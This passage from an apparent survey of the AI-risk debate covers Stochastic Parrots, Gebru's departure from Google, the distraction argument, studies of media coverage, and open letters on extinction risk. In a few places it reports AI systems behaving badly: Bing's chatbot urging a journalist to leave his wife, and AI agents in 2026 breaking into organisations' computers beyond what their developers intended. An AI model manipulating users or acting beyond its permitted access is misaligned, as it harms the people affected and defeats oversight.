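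The first is about environmental harm. An earlier study had estimated that developing one language model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the environmental effects of English-language models when nobody was building similar ones in their language.

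The second step is that a very large collection of text from the internet is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI gathered the training text for GPT-2, an early model, by following links from Reddit, where 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Filtering can make the sample even less representative. One widely used collection left out any page containing one of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and so lost pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. Nobody can inspect a collection that size afterwards, so the paper recommends gathering only as much text as a team can document.

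The third step is that language models do not understand anything. They learn from the form of language without access to its meaning, so a model that scores high on a test of understanding has only found a way around the test. Bender and colleagues call such a model a stochastic parrot (*stochastic* means governed by chance) and describe it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability.

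Finally, people automatically assume that somebody meant what they are reading. They therefore read meaning into text that a program produced without any, and they trust it because it is fluent, even though nobody is accountable for it. The paper's examples include mass-produced posts for extremist message boards and the arrest of a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew.

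Some of these steps have held up better than others. In 2021 Google researchers, who had better records but also a stake in the result, calculated that the 284 tonnes had really been about three. The claim about understanding has fared worse. Systems built on language models have since reached Olympiad standard in mathematics and broken into other organisations' computers, and it's hard to see how a program could do either without tracking what its symbols refer to. One can still argue that such systems lack meaning in some philosophical sense, but that is no longer much of a guide to what they can do. The points about data and accountability don't depend on the claim about understanding, because a model that understood its sources perfectly could still repeat their prejudices.

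The third step matters to the wider debate, though, because anyone who accepts it has little reason to fear that language models will ever escape human control, and will think people who do fear it are either gullible or insincere.

### Gebru leaves Google

By 2020 Gebru was co-leading Google's AI ethics team, where several of her co-authors also worked. That November Google told her to withdraw the paper. Both sides described what happened in emails reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru wrote that she had told the company's policy staff about the paper before starting it and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. Then, at a meeting held the same afternoon it was called, she learned that she had about a week to retract it. Her managers would not tell her who had criticised the paper.

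Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers had received the paper one day before its deadline instead of the usual two weeks. He said the paper ignored work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone consulted. Dean said Google was accepting her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. She said her managers had cited an email in which she accused the company of paying lip service to diversity (Kahn, 2020, *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*). By 4 December more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed a letter supporting her.

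In *Deep Unlearning* (2026), Democracy Now! introduces Gebru as having been fired for writing the paper. The record is more complicated, but both sides agree that the dispute began with Google's demand to withdraw it. Dean had a point about efficiency, as the 284-tonne figure showed, but reviewers usually ask authors to add missing research, and the conference accepted the paper. The episode made the paper famous and gave critics an example of concentrated power, since a company selling language models had tried to stop its own staff from publishing on the models' dangers. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which takes no direction from any AI company.

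### The distraction argument

Crawford had complained in 2016 that concern about superintelligence drew attention away from discrimination, and the complaint persisted. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, conducted before ChatGPT's release, one academic praised the "wonderful stories" in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books but added that a risk that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

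The complaint grew stronger in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that cited *Stochastic Parrots* and called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Three days later Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. They said the letter ignored the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be held accountable for what their products generate.

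The accusation of ignoring present harms was a little unfair, because the letter included a call for ways to mark synthetic media, which the critics said they supported. But the two sides disagreed about more than emphasis. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

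Their argument, and similar ones from other critics, can be set out like this:

1. Public attention, research money and legislators' time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction uses up a share of them that would otherwise go to present harms.
3. AI companies gain from this, because it makes their products look powerful and points regulators at systems that do not exist.
4. Talk of extinction therefore does harm.

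The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If that premise is true, the talk does harm whether or not any company gains from it. Companies might still profit from the talk if the premise is false, but not through distraction.

The fullest defence of the first two premises is *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues published soon after a joint statement on extinction risk in May 2023. They point out that governments pass only so many laws a year, and argue that the two sets of problems can call for opposite rules. Someone who fears losing control of AI may want to restrict the open release of models, while someone who fears monopoly may want more of it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so at least one senior figure in the industry publicly opposed making extinction risk a priority.

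Others put more weight on the third premise. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 argued that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". El Louadi adds that this image leads people to accept present harms in exchange for averting an apocalypse.

### The answers

The philosopher Huw Price, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre CSER, replied to the editorial in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024). He starts from the risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he thinks a technology that could kill everybody should be at least that safe. He argues that *Nature* would need very strong grounds to set the worry aside and that it had none. He also objects to its remarks about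 the motives of worried scientists. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, managers had dismissed engineers' warnings that cold weather would damage its seals.

Richards and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They compare the argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty makes even a tiny chance of hell outweigh everything else. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Ord's estimate of one in ten is not tiny, but Richards and colleagues would reject it because they regard extinction by a rogue AI as extremely unlikely. So the two sides mostly disagree about the odds. Price's rule implies that somebody should take the risk seriously, but not how much parliamentary time it deserves. Richards and colleagues accept that some research on the risk should continue, and object chiefly to calling it a global priority.

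Another answer is that concern about one risk from AI can increase concern about others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, takes this view and calls the claim of distraction untrue. A person who reads that AI might escape control may become more willing to regulate it for other reasons too.

A Californian bill, SB 1047, shows how hard the premises are to separate. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They cite the bill as evidence that extinction fears were shaping policy. The Center for AI Safety, the group behind the May 2023 statement, helped draft SB 1047. The bill took up legislators' time, which supports the second premise. But it would also have required safety tests and made companies legally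 liable, and several of the largest companies opposed it, which counts against the third.

### An experimental test

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether extinction stories make people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

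One group of participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Another group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

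The extinction headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group, was less consistent:

| Rating of present harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability of causing them (1–5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
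| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they had run, only the February increase was clearly more than chance. If the distraction argument were right, ratings should have fallen. The only fall in the table, the lower rating of impact in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in June also considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

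This is good evidence against a simple version of the second premise, in which frightening people about extinction makes them care less about bias. It doesn't show much about newspapers, because the comparison was with people who had read nothing, whereas an editor who runs a story about extinction may be leaving out one about biased software. Participants could also rate every risk highly, while legislators with limited time and foundations with limited money have to choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi did not study those choices, which are what worry Richards and colleagues most. The experiments also measured opinions right after people read a few headlines, not after years of reading them.

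Gilardi drew a modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

### Attempts to join the two camps

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued much the same in their 2019 article describing two separate communities of researchers. Their main reason was that early choices about a technology limit later ones. For example, a government that gets used to buying software nobody can explain will find it harder to insist on explanations once the software is running a power grid.

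In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone questioned the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They argued that the labels conflate several distinctions: whether the AI systems in question already exist, how soon their effects will be felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. These distinctions often divide cases differently. For example, a crude program with authority over nuclear weapons would be an existing technology that poses an immediate and extreme danger, which is what worries Richards and colleagues. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh later described how one camp's concerns could lead to the other's, as ordinary harms such as manipulation and insecure systems accumulate until society can no longer absorb a shock.

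These papers make a sound case, but they did little to change who worked with whom, partly because the quarrel was never only about timing. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced both the hope for AGI and the fear of it to a family of ideologies that they link to eugenics. One of these ideologies is longtermism, the view that improving the very distant future is a leading moral priority. People are unlikely to collaborate with someone who links their motives to eugenics. The history that Gebru and Torres describe may explain why some donors care about superintelligence, but it isn't evidence about whether a capable machine would resist correction.

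### Three critical books

By 2025 the present-harms side had its own popular books. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish generative AI, which they find useful though overhyped, from software meant to predict what individuals will do. They argue that such predictive software often barely works. In one contest they describe, 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out from detailed records of their families, and the best entries hardly improved on a simple formula with four inputs. When a court or employer relies on predictive software, the harm comes from its inaccuracy rather than its power.

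*The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, is more sweeping. It treats "artificial intelligence" as a marketing term and argues that people who promise paradise and people who predict doom both overestimate what the machines can do. The journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is a history of OpenAI that compares the company to a colonial empire. Hao interviewed Kenyan workers, some paid less than two dollars an hour, who had read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse to help train OpenAI's products to filter out such material. She later acknowledged that a mix-up of units had hugely inflated the book's figure for water use by a planned data centre in Chile.

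The progress of AI since Bender and Hanna wrote has weakened their case most, because that case depends on the technology being largely a sham. Hao's case doesn't depend on this, since exploited workers are no better off if the product works, and a company with a very capable product has more power to abuse.

### The camps in 2026

The best-known critics have not changed their minds. Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, sometimes called the "alternative Nobel", in 2026. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she says that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei advertise "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. Duran's *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (2026) reports her view that the industry's enormous data centres aren't really necessary. Bender told a local news site in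 November that hype was steering regulators towards hypothetical risks while workers and public services faced concrete ones (The Seattle Focal, *UW's Emily Bender*, 2026).

Some natural allies of the critics who focus on present harms have come to take catastrophic risk more seriously. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026), published in the left-wing American magazine *The Nation* in September 2026, urged readers to fear AI and called for aggressive regulation.

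People who fear extinction now routinely include present harms in their lists of risks. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 and led by Yoshua Bengio, covered loss of control alongside bias, fake images, privacy, job losses and the dominance of a few companies. Both camps name concentrated power and synthetic media as dangers, and both object to companies setting their own rules.

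The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 fit both sides' descriptions of the danger. They harmed organisations, and Gebru would say they happened because companies had tested unreliable products carelessly. The agents also went where their developers had not meant them to go, as Yudkowsky and Soares had warned. Making companies pay for such damage, as Gebru wants, would give them a reason to prevent the next break-in. The threat of a fine would do less to prevent extinction, because the company would not expect to survive to pay it.

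## How generative AI changed the debate and its coverage

In 2017, most of what people feared or hoped for from advanced AI was hypothetical, like Bostrom's paperclip machine. Between 2019 and 2023, five language systems gave people real examples to argue about. Each also raised a question that had previously interested mainly specialists.

### From GPT-2 to Bing

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a passage in passable English for several paragraphs. It turned an opening about scientists finding unicorns in the Andes into a news story with a named discoverer and quotations, though OpenAI needed ten attempts to get that version. The company published only a small version at first because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May, August and November.

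The dispute was over whether researchers should publish a model that other people could misuse. Anima Anandkumar, director of machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and preventing other scientists from checking its work. OpenAI replied that the field needed practice in withholding models before someone built a really dangerous one. In August two young computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 of computing. When OpenAI released the original in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. So the critics were right about GPT-2 itself. OpenAI's argument for practising was still reasonable, but the copy showed that withholding a model may keep it from others for only a few months.

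GPT-3 followed in 2020. It was the same kind of program with over a hundred times as many adjustable numbers, and it could often do a new task, such as translating or answering trivia questions, after seeing a few examples in the user's request. In a test by OpenAI's researchers, people trying to tell its short news articles from human ones were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. These results raised the question of whether simply making such programs bigger would eventually produce general intelligence.

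The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were skeptical of GPT-3. In one of their tests, they gave it a story about someone who adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." OpenAI had not given them access to the model, so a colleague who had access ran the tests. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype about GPT-3 "way too much".

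The next question was whether such a system could have feelings. In June 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, believed the company's unreleased chatbot LaMDA was sentient. His transcript included the line "I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person". Google replied that hundreds of its staff had talked to LaMDA and no one else had made such claims. It dismissed him the following month. The transcript was weak evidence, since Lemoine had combined several conversations and edited his own questions. A program trained on human writing, including science fiction, could produce that line whether or not it felt anything. Members of the public could not question LaMDA themselves, so they had to choose between Lemoine's account and Google's.

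OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022, free and without a waiting list. The model behind it was a refined version of GPT-3, and developers had been able to pay for similar models for months. The main change was that anyone could now type a question and get an answer. Within a week, the writer Stephen Marche declared in *The Atlantic* that the college essay was dead, and in early January 2023 New York City blocked ChatGPT in its schools. The public was now asking what AI would do to homework, office work and trust in the written word.

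Google and Microsoft hurried to respond. Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited number of testers in February 2023. During a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose of the *New York Times*, it produced messages declaring love for him and urging him to leave his wife. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as saying that companies normally just fix a fault like this and apologise, but that Roose's article had become "one of the most-read stories in The New York Times history".

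This time, people asked whether companies could control the products they were racing to release. Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five turns, which made the behaviour rarer but did not fix its cause.

### Trying it for oneself

ChatGPT had a million users in its first five days, according to Altman, and 100 million a week by November 2023. By October 2025 it had more than 800 million a week (Tech.eu, *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman*). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) put its weekly users at 1.2 billion. These are the company's own counts, but even if they are somewhat generous, far more people have now used a chatbot than have read any book about AI.

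People could now check some claims about AI for themselves. Anyone who had heard that ChatGPT could write a decent essay, or that it invented references, could confirm it in an afternoon. Marcus and Davis would no longer have needed a colleague's account to test a model. But trying a chatbot shows only what that one can do that day, and reveals little about later systems or unreleased models. People still depended on specialists' reports for the most alarming questions. They learned of the 2026 break-ins by AI agents, for example, from companies and government testers.

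Specialists had trouble keeping up too. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a manager identified as Diana, interviewed in 2023, said that in her field "your skill set becomes antiquated overnight". The study combined a computer analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets with 57 interviews of people who worked in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. It found three main disputes: whether developers design an AI system's abilities or the abilities emerge as the system grows, whether AI is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed AI up or slow it down. GPT-3, LaMDA and Bing had each brought one of these disputes to a wider public.

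### Before and after ChatGPT

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the best comparison of news coverage before and after ChatGPT's launch. The researchers collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 heavily visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*, published in the six months before and after the launch. Software labelled the situation described in each sentence about AI. In "artists warn against AI images", for example, it would identify a warning, a speaker and a topic. The researchers used these labels to find language about danger, and two of them read a random sample of 400 such sentences.

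| | Six months before | Six months after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with danger-related language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Sampled danger sentences in which AI was the source of the danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Sampled danger sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |
| Articles mentioning AGI | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

The ranges show the two readers' separate results. Both judged that AI was the danger in about a third of the sentences before the launch and about two thirds after it. More of the earlier sentences described AI as a defence against some other danger, or did not clearly present it as either. Much of the change came from stories about fraud, abuse and cheating.

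The growth in volume mattered more than the change in tone. On these figures, the number of articles with danger-related language on the sites rose from about 50 a month to about 377. Growth alone would have raised it to about 317. Articles mentioning AGI rose from 15 to 100 but did not become a larger share of the total. Someone who read only AI news would have seen AGI mentioned about as often as before, while a general news reader would have seen it mentioned much more often.

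Other researchers describe the same coverage as fairly positive. For *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), Xian, Li and colleagues gathered 24,827 English-language articles on generative AI, published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. Their software rated 66 percent of the articles neutral and 28 percent positive, leaving about 6 percent negative. But an eighth of the articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. The software was also trained to judge tone from tweets, and it got about a quarter of its test cases wrong.

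The two results are compatible, because a calm article about a new product can still include a sentence on fraud. Xian and colleagues also found that articles on regulation and security were neutral to negative in tone, while those on business were more upbeat. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites several studies to argue that industry sets the terms of most coverage. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, researchers at Manchester and Groningen found more critical coverage in three leading newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. Both accounts could be right, since leading newspapers are a small part of what people read.

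The evidence from social media is patchier. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, examined 21,773 items about language models and health from news sites, research press offices, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, published in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The tone was generally positive and became more so, and posts on TikTok and Reddit rarely mentioned risks. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026) found that posts matching its AI keywords rose from 0.43 percent of all posts on the Reddit forum r/teenagers in 2023–2025 to 1.08 percent in the first seven months of 2026.

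### How much of the coverage was about extinction

Existential risk got a small share of the coverage, even among articles about AI's harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the 16,312 that reported some negative effect of AI and categorize those effects. Existential risk, which they defined to include loss of control, appeared in 7.2 percent of these articles. Societal risks such as job losses and political deception appeared in 50.6 percent, and legal and rights-related risks such as bias and invasion of privacy in 32.9 percent. Environmental risks appeared least often, in 1.9 percent.

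Less than 3 percent of all the AI articles collected were about existential risk. This should reassure critics like Richards and colleagues, who feared that extinction would crowd out everything else, although a front-page story counts the same here as a brief item inside. The percentages are rough. GPT-4o's categories often differed from those chosen by human readers, and the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, partly because of paywalls. Even so, these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 7 and 51 percent.

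The share also varied by region and by the outlet's political leaning. Existential risk reached 9.0 percent in Europe and the Middle East and was lowest in Africa, where societal risks were most prominent. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. Left-leaning outlets mentioned environmental risks more often, in 2.4 percent of such articles compared with 0.7 percent for right-leaning outlets.

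*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same team, compared six countries more closely, using 12,385 articles from the same period and a set of categories developed at MIT. The table shows the share of each country's articles on AI's harms that mentioned each of three kinds of risk. An article could mention more than one.

| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content |
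| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Within the United States, right-leaning outlets covered discrimination more than left-leaning ones did (36.1 percent against 24.9 percent), but the two usually meant different things by it. Right-leaning outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted the founding fathers as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that disadvantaged applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. In covering unsafe systems, left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots with flimsy safeguards, while right-leaning ones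 concentrated on mass harm and extinction.

### Did ChatGPT cause the change?

News coverage of AI was growing long before ChatGPT. Ryazanov and colleagues cite several studies that date the increase to between 2014 and 2016. In one, about 40 percent of all mentions of AI from 1991 to 2018 came from 2018. Others found that coverage was slowly becoming more negative. In the summer of 2022, image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney were attracting attention. Stories about what "AI thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age accounted for more than a fifth of the sentences that described AI in human terms before ChatGPT's launch. The AI workers whom Anthis and colleagues interviewed in 2021 were already complaining about the pace of change.

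The older trend is unlikely to have produced a sixfold jump within months on its own. Coverage rose sharply around ChatGPT's launch, and at most of the sites between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned it by name. Some outlets had hardly covered AI before, and only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the collection came from the first six months. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to have proved a cause, and they found the articles through Google's search engine, which may favour newer pages.

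ChatGPT probably caused the sudden rise in coverage, but it is less clear that the world would look very different today without it. Google already had LaMDA, and other companies were building chatbots. One of these chatbots would probably have reached the public within a year or two and set off a similar rush.

ChatGPT also does not fully explain the attention that extinction received in 2023. It made people curious about AI, but prominent scientists and executives then signed public warnings about the technology. In an article excerpted by OODA Loop, the journalist Will Douglas Heaven noted that public talk had gone from funny sea shanties to human extinction in six months. The comparison by Ryazanov and colleagues ends on 31 May 2023, the day after the best-known of those warnings, so it largely misses the response. Its flat figure for AGI suggests that the chatbot's arrival alone did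 not turn the news towards superintelligence.

### The quieter years

By the end of 2024 several observers thought that the alarm about AI had passed. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), a year-end review hostile to what it calls "AI panic", describes the alarm peaking and then falling, and treats California's SB 1047 and the European Union's AI Act as cautionary tales. According to Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, the investors who compile an annual report on AI found that the safety debate "seemed much cooler". The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) still assumed that the discussion had stopped.

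They offered different explanations. The Centre's was that people had started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, Wong (2025) suggested that ChatGPT no longer shocked people, and that it was hard to fear machines that were still telling people to put glue on pizza. He added that executives had stopped warning about rogue AI and begun warning about Chinese AI, which is a reason to develop AI faster. In December 2025, Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* described people who feared catastrophe as in a precarious position after talk of an investment bubble and a disappointing reception for OpenAI's GPT-5, though they had not changed their minds. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that people in the field used to think AGI was many decades away and now mostly expected it within 20 years or much sooner.

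Everyday use is the weakest of these explanations, because fear of extinction returned strongly in September 2026, when more people were using chatbots than ever before. Disappointment with the technology fits the timing better, since the fear returned after AI agents had done things that were hard to dismiss.

Other concerns meanwhile kept growing. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that the share of companies' annual reports mentioning any risk from AI rose from 9.8 percent in 2023 to 30.4 percent in 2024 and 41.2 percent in 2025. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that jobs, power bills and data centres were turning Americans against AI long before extinction became a mainstream subject.

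The evidence for the fall itself is thin. It consists mostly of the impressions of commentators, some of whom had wanted the subject to go away. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* counted 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, with peaks in October and January and a gradual decline in mid-2025, but those headlines were about AI in general. The 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues ends in October 2024 and gives only one figure for existential risk over the whole period. Testing the claim properly would require monthly counts of both extinction stories and all AI stories from 2022 to 2026. If total coverage doubled while extinction's share of it halved, the number of extinction stories would stay the same.

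The lull also had interruptions. El Louadi, a critic of the extinction argument, saw "a dramatic resurgence" of it in 2025, with *AI 2027* in April and Yudkowsky and Soares's book in September. Wong noticed signs of a revival in August 2025. The evidence shows only that extinction was less prominent in 2024 than in 2023, and that it returned to the news intermittently before 2026.

This looks a little like the "issue-attention cycle" that the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. In his account, the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises how much a solution would cost and gradually loses interest, although the problem remains and can occasionally recapture attention. The early part fits reasonably well. But one rise, one poorly measured fall and one return are not enough to establish a cycle, and the return had causes other than the public's changing mood.

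In August 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Wong published another article in *The Atlantic*, "It May Be Time to Panic About AI". Holmes forwarded it to a mailing list in *P(doom) rising* (2026) and invited readers to talk him out of his alarm. Wong dated the start of the crisis to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced its first "reasoning model", a system trained to work through long and difficult problems. The earlier panic about AI had subsided that same year.

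## Open letters and joint statements by experts

The warnings that brought extinction into the news in 2023 were joint statements, which an organiser writes and many people sign. The organiser decides how long the text will be, how specific a demand to make, whom to ask and when to publish. These choices conflict because each extra sentence gives someone a reason to refuse, and a specific demand puts off people who share the worry but prefer another remedy.

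Six statements stand out between 2017 and 2026:

| Statement | Launch | Signers | What they asked for | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asilomar principles | January 2017 | 5,720 people | That developers follow 23 principles on safety, ethics and long-term risk | Nobody enforces them |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | 31,810 people | A halt of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No pause |
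| Statement on AI Risk | May 2023 | More than 350 scientists, executives and others at launch | That the world treat extinction from AI as a priority | No agreed way to check |
| Red-lines call | September 2025 | Over 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | An enforceable international agreement on what AI must never do, by the end of 2026 | No agreement |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | 134,015 people | A prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | No prohibition |
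| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | 1,324 employees of AI companies within a week | US support for an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI | No such commitment from Washington |

### From principles to a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) came out of the January 2017 conference at which Musk spoke about superintelligence. Most of the principles cover matters such as research funding, privacy and shared prosperity. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The last five concern machines far more capable than any that existed at the time. In these, the signers called for strict control of systems that improve or copy themselves.

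The Asilomar AI Principles contain little that anyone would refuse to sign. However, *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (Hibbard, 2017) objected that the two principles on transparency were too narrow. They covered only the causes of harm and the reasoning behind court decisions, and left out what advanced systems are for and how they work. A bigger weakness was that no principle required a particular person or company to act by a particular date. California's legislature endorsed the principles in a non-binding resolution in 2018.

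The Future of Life Institute's next major letter on AI, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was much more specific. It appeared about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind the first ChatGPT. The letter, almost 600 words long, quotes the Asilomar principle that people should manage advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources", which the signers said was not happening. It also quotes OpenAI's statement that "at some point" leading developers might need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The signers replied, "We agree. That point is now."

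In 2023, the organisers of the Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a public and verifiable pause in advanced AI development that would include every important developer. If the companies wouldn't agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to stop AI research in general or take existing products off the market.

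Early reports counted just over 1,100 names on the letter, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented, according to Fortune (2023). Some of the names were false, including those of Xi Jinping and LeCun, who said he disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute stopped displaying new names while it caught up with checking them. The hoaxes were embarrassing but don't discredit the thousands of real signers, including Bengio, Russell and Musk.

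No pause followed the letter. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, its next large model. Musk had registered his own AI company in the same month as the letter. Altman told a Senate hearing on 16 May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. OpenAI therefore came fairly close to doing what the letter asked, but for its own reasons, with nobody checking, and while its competitors kept working.

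In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on AI law responded with their own letter, which asked world leaders to hold a summit on AI. The pause letter helped prompt this, though GPT-4 might have alarmed them anyway.

Two MIT students, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked the first hundred signers of the letter calling for a pause why they had signed. Relatively few of those who answered thought AI was about to threaten humanity itself, and many had not expected a pause to happen. The letter's length helps explain this. It raises propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and machines that might replace people, so someone could sign because of one of these concerns without sharing the others. The length also gave opponents more to attack, and within days the *Stochastic Parrots* researchers, whose paper the letter cited, criticized its reference to "digital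 minds".

### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety kept its statement of 30 May 2023 to 22 words. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It names no company, law or date. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement.

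The preamble on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* page says that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. The statement was meant to make this easier. A researcher who feared extinction but expected ridicule from colleagues could now find those colleagues among the signatories. Game theorists call it *common knowledge* when everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. A list of signatories can create common knowledge even if the statement proposes no policy.

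The statement's brevity attracted people who had not signed the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, the heads of the three best-known AI laboratories. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods who had just left Google, and David Silver, one of the scientists behind AlphaGo. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, which avoided the false names that had appeared on the pause letter.

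Some critics thought the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk neglected present harms. In the press release, the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had already named misuse and misinformation as immediate risks that society should also address. But newspapers quoted the statement itself, which mentions neither.

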